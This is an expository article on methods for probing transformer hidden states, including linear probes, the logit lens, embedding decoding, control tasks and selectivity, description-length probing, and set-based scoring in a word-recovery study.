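# Controls for Probing Hidden Representations in Transformer Layers

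## Hidden states and the methods that read them

Probing is a way to find out what information a neural network holds at the intermediate stages of its computation. A language model turns input text into output text by computing long lists of numbers that people cannot interpret directly. Researchers apply a decoding method to those numbers and check whether it recovers some property of the text, such as a word's part of speech, the identity of a word, or the answer to a question. If it does, they usually conclude that the model represents the property, and often that it does so in a particular place. Either conclusion can be wrong, because the decoding method may have supplied the information itself, and information found in one place may belong to another. Most current probing research is on transformers, the type of network behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude.

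### The grid of hidden states

Before a transformer processes text, a tokenizer splits it into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or single characters from a fixed vocabulary. For example, Lincroft, Chan and colleagues note in *PatchLens* (2026) that the tokenizer for Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, splits "Colosseum" into four tokens. The transformer looks up each token in its input embedding matrix, a table with one row of numbers for every vocabulary item. From then on, every position in the text has a vector, typically a few thousand numbers long.

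These vectors pass through a stack of layers, often several dozen. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on each position separately. Neither part replaces the vector it receives. It computes an update and adds it on. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the step from one layer to the next roughly as follows, leaving out the normalisation that rescales the vectors along the way:

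a(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + Attn(h(ℓ−1))

h(ℓ) = a(ℓ) + MLP(a(ℓ))

h(ℓ) denotes the vectors after layer ℓ, and h(0) denotes the embedding rows that the model looks up at the start. h(ℓ) equals h(0) plus every update from every layer up to ℓ. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. h(0) stays in the sum unless a later update cancels it, so a trace of the input token can remain readable many layers up even if no layer has done anything with it.

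A hidden state is the vector at one token position after one layer. The hidden states for one input form a grid, with a column for each position and a row for each layer. A text of 20 tokens in a model with 32 layers gives 640 cells. Attention in generative language models is causal, so a cell can contain information from its own column and the columns to its left, but not from later positions. In "natural gas", the cells above "gas" may hold information about "natural", but nothing the model took from "gas" can reach the cells above "natural".

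An output matrix (or unembedding matrix) at the top of the grid turns the last hidden state into one score, called a logit, for each vocabulary item. The softmax function then converts these scores into probabilities. The model does this in every column, so it predicts the next token at each position. The few thousand numbers in a hidden state halfway up may therefore hold traces of the token at its own position, the preceding text and the next token.

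### Linear probes

A readout is any method that turns a hidden state into a prediction. Some readouts have parameters that a researcher must train, and a probe is the standard case: a small classifier that learns to predict a property from hidden states while the model itself stays fixed. The commonest version is the linear probe, which Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, define as

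softmax(Ah + b)

where h is the hidden state, A is a matrix with one row for each possible label, and b holds one constant per label. Each row of A picks out a direction, and a label's score rises the further h points along its direction. With only two labels the formula reduces to ordinary logistic regression. An MLP probe puts one or more nonlinear steps between h and the labels, which enables it to find properties that no single direction captures, and also gives it more room to work things out for itself. Even the linear version is not tiny. For 45 part-of-speech tags and hidden states of 4,096 numbers, A has 184,320 adjustable weights.

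To train a probe, the researcher passes a set of texts through the model, saves the hidden states from a chosen layer and position, and gives each saved vector a label, such as "noun" or "verb". Training adjusts A and b until the probe predicts the labels well, while the language model's weights stay fixed. The researcher then measures accuracy on labelled examples that the probe has not seen. If accuracy is high, the property is decodable, meaning that this readout can recover it from these hidden states, but this does not show that the model uses the property. Belinkov points out in *Probing Classifiers*, a critical review of the method, that the accuracy depends on the probe and its dataset as well as on the model and its training data, although papers tend to present it as a fact about the model.

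For example, Ding and Zhang (2026), in *Causal Tongue-Tie*, gave language models yes-or-no questions about cause and effect, some of which described a world at odds with common sense, such as one where smoking prevents lung cancer. They trained a linear probe on the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, using only questions whose answers agree with common sense, and chose the layer on those questions too. Then they froze the probe and applied it to 80 questions where the stated evidence contradicts common sense. On each of eight models, the probe recovered the answer that the evidence supports at least 96.9% of the time, while the models' own answers were right between 35% and 52.5% of the time. So the correct answer could usually be decoded from the hidden state even when the model answered incorrectly.

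### Readouts that need no training

A language model contains matrices that relate vectors to vocabulary items, and researchers can use them in place of a trained probe. *LatentLens* (Krojer, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) describes such readouts as unsupervised versions of linear probing, since a matrix that the model learned during its own training replaces A. These readouts need no labels and have nothing to memorise, but the only answers they can give are vocabulary items.

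The logit lens applies the output matrix to hidden states from earlier layers, as if the model stopped there and had to predict the next token. It scores each vocabulary item by the inner product of the hidden state and that item's output vector. The highest-scoring items form a top-K list, where K is often 5. In one of Lincroft and colleagues' examples, a prompt about the Eiffel Tower, the layer 20 list at "Tower" has "France" first and "Paris" third. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) includes in its formula the normalisation step that the model applies before its output matrix, while Barez and colleagues omit it. Leaving it out can change the order of the list, because many models rescale each dimension by a learned factor during normalisation, although dividing a hidden state by its length would not change the ranking on its own.

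The logit lens is suited to detecting a prediction as it forms, and it works best near the last layer, because the output matrix learned to read that layer. Earlier layers may arrange information in a way that the output matrix does not fit, so a poor reading there is weak evidence that the information is missing. The tuned lens tries to fix this by training a linear map plus a constant for each layer to bring the reading as close as possible to the model's final output. This reintroduces a trained component, and its training target is the final prediction rather than whatever the layer holds. The logit lens also does not always show predictions. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that for BLOOM and OPT 125M, the logit lens's top token was often the input token in more than half of the layers.

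Embedding-matrix decoding compares the hidden state h with the rows of the input embedding matrix W_embed to find the tokens whose input vectors h most resembles. It suits questions about what the model has taken in or assembled from its input. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness*, chose it for that reason. They fed questions to language models one character at a time and searched the hidden states for the canonical tokens, the words and word pieces that the tokenizer would normally have produced. Their readout is softmax(W_embed h). Finding "gas" in the hidden state at the letter "s" would suggest that the model had assembled a vector much like the one it normally receives for the whole word.

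Brunello, Rigamonti and colleagues (2025) built *InTraVisTo*, a tool that displays the grid with a decoded token in each cell. They observe that earlier layers tend to make more sense when decoded with the input matrix, and later layers with the output matrix. Their default readout blends the two, shifting from input to output in proportion to depth. They also noticed that, throughout the layers, a single hidden state often contains vectors for both the input token and the coming output token. If so, the two readouts can decode different tokens from the same cell and both be right.

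### Tied and untied matrices

Some models tie their embedding and unembedding matrices, meaning they use a single matrix for both, which saves many parameters in small models. GPT-2 and the Gemma family tie their matrices, while OLMo 2 and DeepSeek-V3 keep them separate. The Qwen3 family ties them in models with up to 4 billion parameters and separates them from 8 billion. Among the models that Yang and colleagues tested, both sizes of Gemma-2 and the Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters are tied, while the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model is untied.

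In an untied model, the two readouts have little in common. *Representational Capacity* (2026) compared each token's input vector with its output vector in several such models and found them largely orthogonal, so a hidden state can closely match one and barely match the other. In a tied model, embedding-matrix decoding is the same as the logit lens apart from the normalisation step, so a match may reflect either a word in the input or a word the model is about to output.

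In a tied model, "decoding with the input embeddings" means decoding with a shared matrix that is closer to an output matrix than to an input matrix. Lopardo, Harish and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space*, compared tied and untied versions of the open model OLMo-1B. They fitted a linear map to align each pair of matrices, then measured how closely the vectors for the same token agreed, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation. The tied matrix scored 0.719 against the untied output matrix and 0.525 against the untied input matrix. The two versions were trained on somewhat different data, but a second pair of models, GPT-Neo and Pythia, gave the same order (0.637 and 0.507).

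This matters when comparing models. If the readout recovers more words from Gemma-2 than from the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, the matrix could account for part of the difference. Within the Qwen2.5 family, Yang and colleagues found weaker early recovery in the two smaller, tied models than in the large untied one, so tying alone does not produce high scores. But these models differ in both size and tying, so the comparison cannot rule out an effect of tying.

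### Four choices, and what a control is

Every experiment of this kind fixes a layer, a position, a readout and a scoring rule. Instead of using a single position, a researcher may average the hidden states over several, which is called pooling. The scoring rule defines what counts as success, which may be the right label, the right token ranked first, or the right token in the top five.

Suppose a researcher enters the question "What is natural gas?" into a model character by character and wants to know whether the model has rebuilt the token "gas". Each of the following methods could give a high score even if the model never formed the word at its own three letters. If she tries every layer and reports the best, one lucky layer out of dozens decides the result. If she reads the hidden state above the question mark, she may find "gas" because attention carried information over from the three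 letters, or because the model is preparing an answer that mentions gas. A trained MLP probe might assemble the word itself from "g", "a" and "s" stored as separate letters. And if she accepts "gas" in the top-5 list of any position (set-based matching), the question's 17 characters, not counting spaces, give it 85 places to appear.

Such effects can be large. Krojer and colleagues studied models that take both images and text, in which each image patch occupies a position in the grid, as a token does. They decoded the hidden states of image patches in three ways, and GPT-5 judged whether any of the top five descriptions fitted the patch. Averaged over 15 models, the logit lens made 24% of patches interpretable and embedding-matrix decoding 32%. Their own method, which compares a hidden state with stored hidden states of words in sentences, reached 68%. A researcher who used only the logit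 lens would have concluded that most image patches are not interpretable. The 68% figure needs some care because the stored sentences are image captions, and a word from a caption is more likely to fit a picture by chance than an arbitrary word from the vocabulary.

A control tests one alternative explanation for a probe's high score by changing or holding fixed the suspected cause and checking whether the score stays high. Ding and Zhang ran several controls. "Yes" was the correct answer to 47.5% of their test questions, so always giving the same answer could not have produced the probe's accuracy. They also repeated the test at layers 8 and 16, chosen beforehand so that they could not select the layers with the best results, and accuracy stayed above 91.9%. A logit lens at the same depth as the probe scored between 50% and 58.3%, close to guessing, which means that the probe was not simply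 picking up an answer already in output form. They also trained a probe on shuffled labels, which is similar to the control tasks that measure how much a probe can memorise, and it scored 30 to 36 percentage points below the real probe.

None of these comparisons shows at which token the model works out the answer. Ding and Zhang took every hidden state from the last token of the prompt, which can draw on all the tokens before it. Their result shows that the answer can be decoded there, but the model may have worked it out at an earlier token and copied it across.

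## Controls on what the probe itself can learn

Training can turn a probe's weights into a lookup table from words to labels. Suppose a probe correctly labels "the" as a determiner. The hidden state may encode that the word is a determiner, and the probe may use that information. But the hidden state also contains information about the word's identity, so the probe may instead have learned from the labelled examples to map "the" to "determiner". Testing on new sentences does not separate these explanations, because most of their words also occurred in the training sentences.

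Researchers have several controls for this problem and for related ones, and most of them apply only to trained probes.

### How a control task works

Hewitt and Liang built a task that a probe can solve only by memorising. They call it a control task, and each one accompanies a real task. Their main example is part-of-speech tagging with the 45 tags of the Penn Treebank, a collection of English news text that linguists annotated by hand. The procedure has four steps:

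1. For each distinct word in the vocabulary, draw one of the 45 tags at random. Common tags keep their higher probability.
2. Give every occurrence of the word that tag, whatever the sentence. If "run" draws "preposition", it counts as a preposition everywhere.
3. Train a probe of the same design on the same hidden states to predict the random tags.
4. Measure its accuracy on new sentences, and subtract this from the accuracy of the probe for the real tags.

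The result is the probe's selectivity:

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

Grammatical information does not help the probe predict the random tags. The probe has to identify each word from its hidden state and output the tag it learned for that word. It can only guess the tag of a word that was absent from training, so the highest possible control accuracy is the share of test words that also occurred in training, plus any correct guesses on the rest.

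Some tasks have no fixed set of labels. In dependency edge prediction, for example, the probe must point to the word on which a given word grammatically depends, as a subject depends on its verb. Hewitt and Liang randomly assigned each distinct word one of three rules: always point to the word itself, to the first word of the sentence, or to the last.

High selectivity means that the probe does well on the real labels but is poor at memorising arbitrary ones. A probe with low selectivity could have memorised the real labels, but low selectivity does not show that it did.

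### The results on ELMo

Hewitt and Liang tested probes on ELMo, a language model from 2018 that uses recurrent networks instead of a transformer. It has two layers that take context into account, on top of word vectors that do not. Their part-of-speech results for the first of these layers, in per cent, were:

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
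| Linear, with dropout | 97.1 | 67.3 | 29.8 |
| Linear, restricted to 10 dimensions | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| MLP, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| MLP, with dropout | 97.5 | 93.4 | 4.1 |
| MLP, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The linear probe and the standard one-layer MLP differ in accuracy by 0.1 points on the real tags, too little to favor either probe, but by 21.6 points on the random ones. The MLP can recall an arbitrary tag for almost any word, so its 97.3% accuracy on the real tags is much weaker evidence about ELMo than the linear probe's accuracy.

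Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the probe during training, was the most popular way to restrain probes at the time, but it slightly lowered the MLP's selectivity. Cutting the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 worked far better, raising selectivity while lowering accuracy on the real task by only 0.1 points. Training on 4,000 or 400 sentences instead of 39,832 also raised selectivity in part-of-speech tagging, presumably because a probe needs fewer examples to learn a grammatical pattern than a long list of arbitrary tags. In dependency edge prediction, the smaller training sets also substantially reduced accuracy on the real task.

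Later work suggests why the small hidden layer was effective. In *The Low-Dimensional Linear Geometry of Contextualized Word Representations*, Hernandez and Andreas (2021) compressed the hidden states of ELMo and of BERT, an early transformer, before probing them, and learned which dimensions to keep during training. Between 4 and 10 dimensions were enough to come within five points of the best part-of-speech accuracy, while the random tags needed 128 or 256 in every layer but one. A narrow probe can therefore learn parts of speech but can't memorize a separate tag for each word. The random version of dependency edge prediction was an exception, needing at most 23 dimensions. Hernandez and Andreas suspect that this task is too easy because it has only three rules.

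The dependency results also show that the simplest probe is not always the best choice. A one-layer MLP scored 92.3% on the real task and 93.0% on the control task, so its selectivity was negative. A bilinear probe, which is the equivalent of a linear probe for pairs of words, had a selectivity of 6.6 points but scored only 89.0% on the real task. Even after Hewitt and Liang tuned each probe for selectivity, an MLP with two hidden layers was still more accurate than the bilinear probe, at 92.8% against 91.0%. They concluded that a bilinear probe cannot extract some of ELMo's information about syntax.

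Powerful probes can also combine pieces of information that the model represents separately. In the Penn Treebank, "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." is labeled as a singular proper noun. The MLP probe often tagged such words as plural proper nouns, while the linear probe made this error much less often. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the MLP detected a plural ending and a proper name separately and combined them itself.

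In Hewitt and Liang's most cited result, the linear probe was more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but its selectivity was lower on the first layer (26.0 points against 31.4). They attribute this to the first layer being closer to the word vectors, which makes it easier for a probe to identify words and use their identity as a shortcut to their tags. If so, the first layer's small lead in accuracy need not mean that it represents parts of speech better.

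### Control tasks on current models

ELMo is now of historical interest, and its scores are weak evidence about current transformers. But Barez and colleagues still present control tasks as the baseline for judging a probe's accuracy, and several studies from 2025 and 2026 apply them to recent models.

*Model Internal Sleuthing* (Li and Subramani, 2025) is the broadest control-task study, covering 25 models from BERT to Llama-3.1-8B. It probed for a word's inflection, such as past tense or plural, and its lexeme, the dictionary word behind it ("walk" for "walked"). The control task assigned each word form a random label, and selectivity was the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control. In English, linear probes recovered inflection with an accuracy of 0.9 to 1.0 in all layers and a selectivity of about 0.4 to 0.6. Lexeme accuracy started between 0.8 and 1.0 in the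 early layers and fell with depth, but its selectivity stayed close to zero. Linear probes were on average more selective than MLPs for both properties, as in earlier work on ELMo.

Li and Subramani take the near-zero selectivity to mean that surface correlations explain most of the early lexeme accuracy. The design of the task could also explain it. A word form nearly always belongs to a single lexeme, so predicting the lexeme amounts to giving each word form a fixed label, which is also what the control task requires. Accuracy on the two tasks could therefore be close even in a model that grouped "walk" with "walked". Selectivity is most informative for properties that many different words share, such as tense.

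The opposite difficulty arises with properties that depend mostly on the sentence. In *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026) followed 12 properties through 19 stages in the training of two models from Pythia, a family of open models that researchers often use to study training. They used selectivity to measure how decodable each property was. Selectivity was negative at every stage for two properties, a word's depth in the grammatical tree and its distance from the word it depends on. These properties vary from sentence to sentence, while the random labels depend only on the word, which a linear probe can easily read off. The negative values do not show that the information was missing, and selectivity for both properties rose steadily as the models trained.

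Wang and colleagues also found that control accuracy barely changed during training, so for many properties the selectivity curve was nearly the raw accuracy curve shifted up or down. They tested whether a signal in the training loss appeared before a property's steepest rise in decodability, and using raw scores instead of selectivity changed the answer for only one of the 12 properties in each model. The control may make little difference in studies of when a score rises rather than how high it is.

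Researchers can also use selectivity to compare positions. *Cosine Misleads* (2026) studied five variants of a model that handles images and text, using linear probes to predict which of four answer letters the model would give. Selectivity was above 25 points at the position where the model produces its answer, but below 10 points at a position where the model feeds one of its own internal vectors back in as input. Without the control, some of the accuracy at the second position might have been mistaken for information about the answer.

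### Shuffled labels

A simpler control shuffles the real labels among the examples. This tests something different from a control task, in which "run" has the same random tag in every sentence, so a probe can learn the tag and reuse it. After an ordinary shuffle, "run" may be labeled a noun in one sentence and a comma in the next, so even a very large probe has no rule to apply to the test sentences and can only guess.

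Shuffling therefore shows what score the experiment produces when the labels are unrelated to the representations, not how much a probe can memorise about words. If a shuffled-label probe scores above the guessing rate, test examples may have leaked into the training set. If the researcher also repeated the choice of layer for the shuffled labels, the high score may instead come from a lucky pick among dozens of layers. Ding and Zhang's shuffled-label probe was a check of this kind.

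Both procedures are now called selectivity. Barez and colleagues describe control tasks as random labels assigned to inputs, which fits either one. Kokot and Poelman (2025), in *Type and Complexity Signals in Multilingual Question Representations*, trained probes to tell yes-or-no questions from questions with words like "who" or "when". They computed selectivity by subtracting the probe's accuracy on shuffled labels from its accuracy on the real ones, then dividing by the shuffled-label accuracy. Their English probe was right 97.3% of the time and had a selectivity of 0.95, which fits a control accuracy of about 50%. By the same formula, Hewitt and Liang's linear probe would score 0.37. The scores differ largely because the two studies used different kinds of control, so a reader needs to know which kind a study used before comparing its selectivity with another's.

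Researchers can also shuffle labels in larger units to preserve some of their structure. *Refit the Probe* (2026) describes probes that track a changing quantity along a sequence, such as whether a running count is odd or even. The control gave each sequence the complete list of labels from another sequence, which preserved any tendency for certain labels to occur at certain positions. For the odd-or-even task, control accuracy stayed between 49.8% and 50.2%, the level achievable from position alone, while the real probes reached at least 99.97%. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) assigns one random label to each position instead of each word.

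### Keeping test words out of training

To guard against a probe memorising words, a researcher can test it only on words that were not in its training set. Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) did this in *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* when they tested whether models represent the number of times a letter occurs in a word. They argue that keeping the training and test words separate makes a control task unnecessary. A probe that had only memorised a count for each training word would have no stored counts for the test words.

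Datta and colleagues' argument holds for whole words but not for all parts of words. When a word had several tokens, they usually took the hidden state of the last one, and different words can end in the same token. If a tokenizer splits off "ness", a probe could learn that words ending in it contain at least two of the letter "s", and apply this to new words even if the model represents no count. In a separate test on single tokens, they put different tokens in the training and test sets, so the probe could not rely on having seen a token before.

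Control tasks work poorly when a probe is tested on held-out words, because random labels for new words are impossible to predict. The control score then drops to the guessing level or below. Wang and colleagues had this problem when they probed for statistics on how often short token sequences occur, with no sequence in both the training and test sets. They measured performance by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and negative for predictions worse than always guessing the average. The control scores were all negative, so subtracting them from the real scores made selectivity higher than the real scores, and for some properties above 1.

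Another drawback of testing on unseen words is that they are mostly rare, because almost every common word in running text turns up in any training set of reasonable size. *Measuring Memorization Effect in Word-Level Neural Networks Probing* (2020) describes a fairer comparison. It splits the training sentences into two random halves and trains the probe on one. "Seen" words occur only in that half, and "unseen" words occur only in the other, so the two groups are equally rare. The gap in accuracy between them measures how much the probe memorises with the real labels.

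In a test on a Czech-to-English translation model, the gap depended heavily on the probe's input and the amount of training data. A linear probe on plain word vectors, trained on 50 sentences, scored 98.5% on seen words and 74.3% on unseen ones. With 30,000 sentences, the gap shrank to about 5 points. On the encoder's output, which reflects context, a linear probe trained on 30,000 sentences had no gap, while an MLP still had a gap of 1.6 points. The method cannot test very common words, because they occur in both halves.

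For properties of whole texts, the unit to hold out is larger. In *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning*, Yu, Kong and colleagues (2026) probed five language models for features that bear on blame, such as whether a person in a story acted intentionally. Many of the stories came from a small set of templates, so a probe might have learned to recognise a template and predict its usual answer. They therefore sorted these stories into eight scenario types and always tested on a type absent from training.

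### Text-only baselines and random projections

A probe can be accurate without memorising and still show nothing about what the model computed, because the words of the text may be enough to predict the answer. To check this, researchers train a classifier on the text alone, often using TF-IDF features. TF-IDF represents a text by how often each word or word piece occurs in it, giving more weight to those that few other texts contain. It ignores word order and uses no language model.

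Kokot and Poelman's study of questions compared TF-IDF classifiers with probes on Glot500-m, a model that covers more than 500 languages, and the results differed by language. In English, the best probe reached 97.3% and the best TF-IDF classifier 83.6%. In Arabic, a TF-IDF classifier reached 97.4% and the best probe only 85.7%. Arabic marks many yes-or-no questions with a particle, so counting words is enough. Glot500-m may still encode the particle, because Kokot and Poelman averaged the hidden states of all tokens in the question, which may have diluted a signal carried by one token.

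A single token can be enough for a strong baseline. Wang and colleagues trained probes to predict whether the next verb in a sentence would be singular or plural. Always choosing the more common answer gave 66.9% accuracy, but a rule that used only the last token before the verb gave 84.7%. All their sentences had at least one distracting noun of the opposite number between subject and verb, as in "the keys to the cabinet", which may be why the last token was so informative. A probe with 80% accuracy would seem well above chance here but do worse than the one-token rule.

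Yu and colleagues ran several controls on probes for intention and obligation. The probes reached nearly 90% accuracy in the larger models, compared with 50% for guessing. With shuffled labels, accuracy stayed near 50%. In three of the five models, all with at least 4 billion parameters, the probes also beat, in most layers, a TF-IDF classifier that used only the story's text. For the two smallest models, this comparison doesn't show whether the hidden states contain information beyond the story's wording.

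Another control was to train probes on random projections, which mix the thousands of numbers in each hidden state into 64 using random weights. A random projection roughly preserves which texts resemble each other overall, but loses much of the finer detail. The ordinary probes generally did better, so broad resemblance between stories is unlikely to account for the whole result. This control is weaker than the others because the ordinary probes take thousands of numbers as input rather than 64, and so have many more weights, which could also explain some of their advantage.

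### Untrained networks

Even a network with random weights mixes information from neighbouring words into each hidden state, and a probe may be able to use that information. Running the same probe on an untrained copy of the network shows how much of the score does not depend on the model's training.

The result of an untrained-model control depends on which weights the researcher leaves untrained. Hewitt and Liang passed ELMo's trained word vectors through untrained recurrent layers, and a linear probe on the output still tagged 96.3% of words correctly. The second layer of the real ELMo scored 96.6%, so by accuracy alone, training the recurrent layers seems to have added almost nothing. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, reset all the weights of GPT-2, including its word vectors. An MLP probe's part-of-speech accuracy fell from 94.0% to 47.9%, and its accuracy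 at naming entity types, such as person or date, fell from 88.4% to 35.9%. Resetting everything tests the contribution of training as a whole, whereas Hewitt and Liang's control tests only what the layers after the word vectors contribute.

### Does selectivity measure the probe or the representation?

A probe's accuracy on a control task depends on the hidden states as well as on the probe. Hewitt and Liang reasoned that hidden states cannot contain information about random tags, so success on the task must come from the probe. Li and colleagues tested this by running the control task on both the trained and the reset GPT-2. The MLP probe's accuracy fell from 69.6% on the trained network to 45.7% on the reset one, and a linear probe's fell from 48.8% to 35.8%. To recall a word's random tag, a probe must first recognise the word, and some hidden states make this easier than others.

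Li and colleagues took up the question because two controls gave conflicting results for their own method, an alternative to probes. In this method, a researcher trains a short series of vectors to place before the text, and GPT-2 predicts the label. On the reset network the method scored 13.1%, barely more than the 12.6% for always choosing the most common tag, which suggested that it learns very little by itself. Yet its selectivity on the trained network was the lowest of the three methods, at 19.8 points against 24.4 for the MLP and 40.8 for the linear probe. They concluded that selectivity was misleading. But the method recalled 74.5% of the random tags on the trained network, so it can memorise when the layers are trained. Its failure on the reset network may only show that it cannot steer random layers.

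Control accuracy also varies between the layers of one model. Hernandez and Andreas found that it fell from 95% on ELMo's word vectors to 88% and 82% on the two layers above. In BERT it fell from 80% at layer 4 to 68% at layer 12.

Selectivity still works for comparing probes on the same hidden states, since word identity is then equally available to each probe. Hewitt and Liang's comparison of linear probes with MLPs is therefore unaffected. Between layers or models, selectivity can rise either because the property has become easier to decode or because the words have become harder to recognise. In ELMo, the words became harder to recognise. From the first layer to the second, accuracy fell by 0.6 points on the real tags and by 6.0 on the random tags, so selectivity rose by 5.4 points. This rise suggests that the probe relied less on word identity at the second layer, but it is not evidence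 that the second layer holds more information about parts of speech. Reporting both accuracies lets readers see which one changed.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) raises a separate objection, arguing that random tags remove the ambiguity of real language, so the ideal solution to a control task is pure memorisation. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but in a control task it has only one tag. The paper proposes keeping the real labels and degrading the representation instead, for example by replacing each hidden state with a fixed vector for the word, to measure how much information the context adds.

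The two approaches may differ less than this suggests. According to *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020), they have very similar errors if both use cross-entropy, a score that takes the probe's confidence into account. In tests on English, French and Spanish, the two approaches' rankings of probes were only weakly correlated (between 0.09 and 0.16). But switching from accuracy to cross-entropy within one approach changed the ranking about as much as switching approaches did.

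### Measuring the effort: description length

Accuracy records how well a probe does in the end and ignores how hard it was to get there. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure both together. They imagine that Alice has a set of hidden states with their labels, Bob has only the hidden states, and Alice must send him the labels in as few bits as possible. If both of them already had a trained probe p, the message would need

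L = −Σ log₂ p(yᵢ | hᵢ)

bits, where yᵢ is the label for hidden state hᵢ. A confident correct prediction costs almost nothing, and a confident wrong one costs a lot. But Bob does not have the probe, so the message must also cover the cost of conveying it. The total is the description length. A probe that has memorised thousands of separate words is expensive to convey, even if its predictions are excellent.

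Voita and Titov compute the total code length in two ways. The variational code includes the bits needed to send the probe's weights, and uses fewer bits for weights that need little precision. The online code avoids sending the weights and needs only an ordinary probe, trained repeatedly. Alice sends the first 0.1% of the labels without any model, at log₂ K bits each for K possible labels. She and Bob then train the same probe on these labels, and Alice uses its predictions to encode the next block. They retrain on everything sent so far and repeat this, with blocks that roughly double in size, until Bob has all the labels. The number of bits per label falls quickly if the labels follow a pattern that shows up in a few examples, and more slowly if the probe must memorise them one word at a time.

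They applied both codes to Hewitt and Liang's tagging task, using an MLP with two hidden layers. With the online code, the results were:

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real / random tags (%) | Description length, real / random tags (kilobits) |
|---|---|---|
| Word vectors | 93.7 / 96.3 | 173 / 302 |
| First layer | 97.5 / 91.9 | 96 / 515 |
| Second layer | 97.3 / 89.4 | 115 / 717 |

On the word vectors, the probe was more accurate on random tags than on real ones, but the random tags took nearly twice as many bits to encode. The variational code gave similar results and also removed unneeded units from the probe. For the real tags, 33 to 75 units remained in each of the probe's second and third stages, compared with 137 to 481 for the random tags.

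Description length was also more stable than accuracy. Voita and Titov tried ten probe designs on the word vectors. Accuracy was higher for the random tags with eight of the designs, but description length was shorter for the real tags with all ten. On the real tags, changing the random seed could change which of ELMo's two upper layers had the higher accuracy, but their order by description length stayed the same.

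A short description may still reflect the probe's reliance on word identity. Sending all the tags without a model would take about 5,100 kilobits, but sending them with only the word vectors, which contain no context, takes 173. Voita and Titov therefore compare the upper layers with the word vectors and with an untrained version of ELMo. For part-of-speech tagging in a second dataset, the code took 192 kilobits with the first layer of the trained model, 294 with the untrained one and 462 with the word vectors, although the accuracies of the trained and untrained versions were only 2.1 points apart. But for deciding whether two expressions refer to the same thing, the variational code was slightly longer for the trained model's second layer than for the untrained network, at 56.8 against 54.3 kilobits.

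For ELMo's layers, whose ranking is disputed, description length gives the same order as accuracy, since the real tags take fewer bits to encode from the first layer than from the second. Subtracting the bits for the real tags from the bits for the random ones, much as selectivity subtracts accuracies, puts the second layer ahead, by 602 kilobits to 419. The subtraction therefore reverses the order of the layers whether the researcher measures accuracy or bits.

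## Set-based matching: counting a hit anywhere in the input

Control tasks and description length do not apply to a readout without trained weights, but a generous scoring rule can still inflate its score. Set-based matching is generous because it counts a hit at any input position. Yang and colleagues used it as the main measure in their study of word recovery.

### Rebuilding words from characters

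Some language models handle text split into single characters surprisingly well, even though such input is very unusual for them. Yang and colleagues tested three models on four sets of multiple-choice questions: ARC-Easy and ARC-Challenge (both on school science), CommonsenseQA and OpenbookQA. The models received each question first in normal tokens and then in single characters. With single characters, accuracy fell by 2.3 to 9.1 percentage points for Qwen2.5-7B, 3.5 to 7.8 for Gemma-2-9B, and 30.8 to 35.8 for Llama-3.2-3B.

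A model could do this by reasoning about the characters directly, or it could first reassemble the words and then process them as usual. Yang and colleagues call the second possibility word recovery and test for it by looking for the canonical tokens in the hidden states.

Suppose the tokenizer would normally turn a text into N canonical tokens, t₁ to t_N, and the model instead receives M characters. The recovery score at a given layer takes four steps:

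1. Decode the hidden state h_j at each character position j with the input embedding matrix: p_j = softmax(W_embed h_j).
2. Keep the K highest-scoring vocabulary items at each position. In the main experiments, K = 5.
3. Pool the lists from all M positions into one set, P = TopK(p₁) ∪ … ∪ TopK(p_M).
4. Collect the distinct canonical tokens in a set T, so that a repeated word counts once, and compute the share of them that P contains:

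R = |T ∩ P| / |T|

The question "What is natural gas?" has five canonical tokens ("What", "is", "natural", "gas" and "?"), and the lists above its 17 characters can add up to 85 different items to P. If P contains all of these tokens except "natural", R is 4/5. If "natural" also appears in the list above the last letter of "gas", R rises to 1.

Yang and colleagues chose this rule to test whether the model had rebuilt the words at any position in the input. They acknowledge that it may overestimate recovery and also report a span-restricted score, which is slightly lower.

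The formula is lenient in two other ways. First, it does not penalize wrong items. In the example, if all 85 items were different, at least 80 would be wrong, but R could still be 1. A layer whose lists vary a lot from position to position therefore has more chances to score than a layer that repeats the same few items. Second, the formula includes targets that the model does not need to rebuild. The question mark is a canonical token and also one of the characters that the model received, so its vector is in the residual stream from the start.

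### The scores

The highest recovery score that each model reached at any layer, in per cent, was:

| Benchmark | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 96.8 | 53.8 | 69.9 |
| ARC-Challenge | 96.6 | 55.4 | 71.2 |
| CommonsenseQA | 96.4 | 51.1 | 55.9 |
| OpenbookQA | 95.7 | 51.6 | 58.6 |

Even at the lowest score, about half of the distinct tokens appeared somewhere in the pooled lists. Splitting words at random into longer fragments instead of characters produced similar patterns.

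A higher recovery score does not always come with better answers. On ARC-Easy, Llama recovered more tokens than Qwen (69.9% against 53.8%), but its accuracy fell by 35.8 points, compared with 2.3 for Qwen. Yang and colleagues found that within a model family, stronger recovery in the early layers is associated with smaller accuracy losses, but they could not explain the differences between families. The readout may contribute to those differences.

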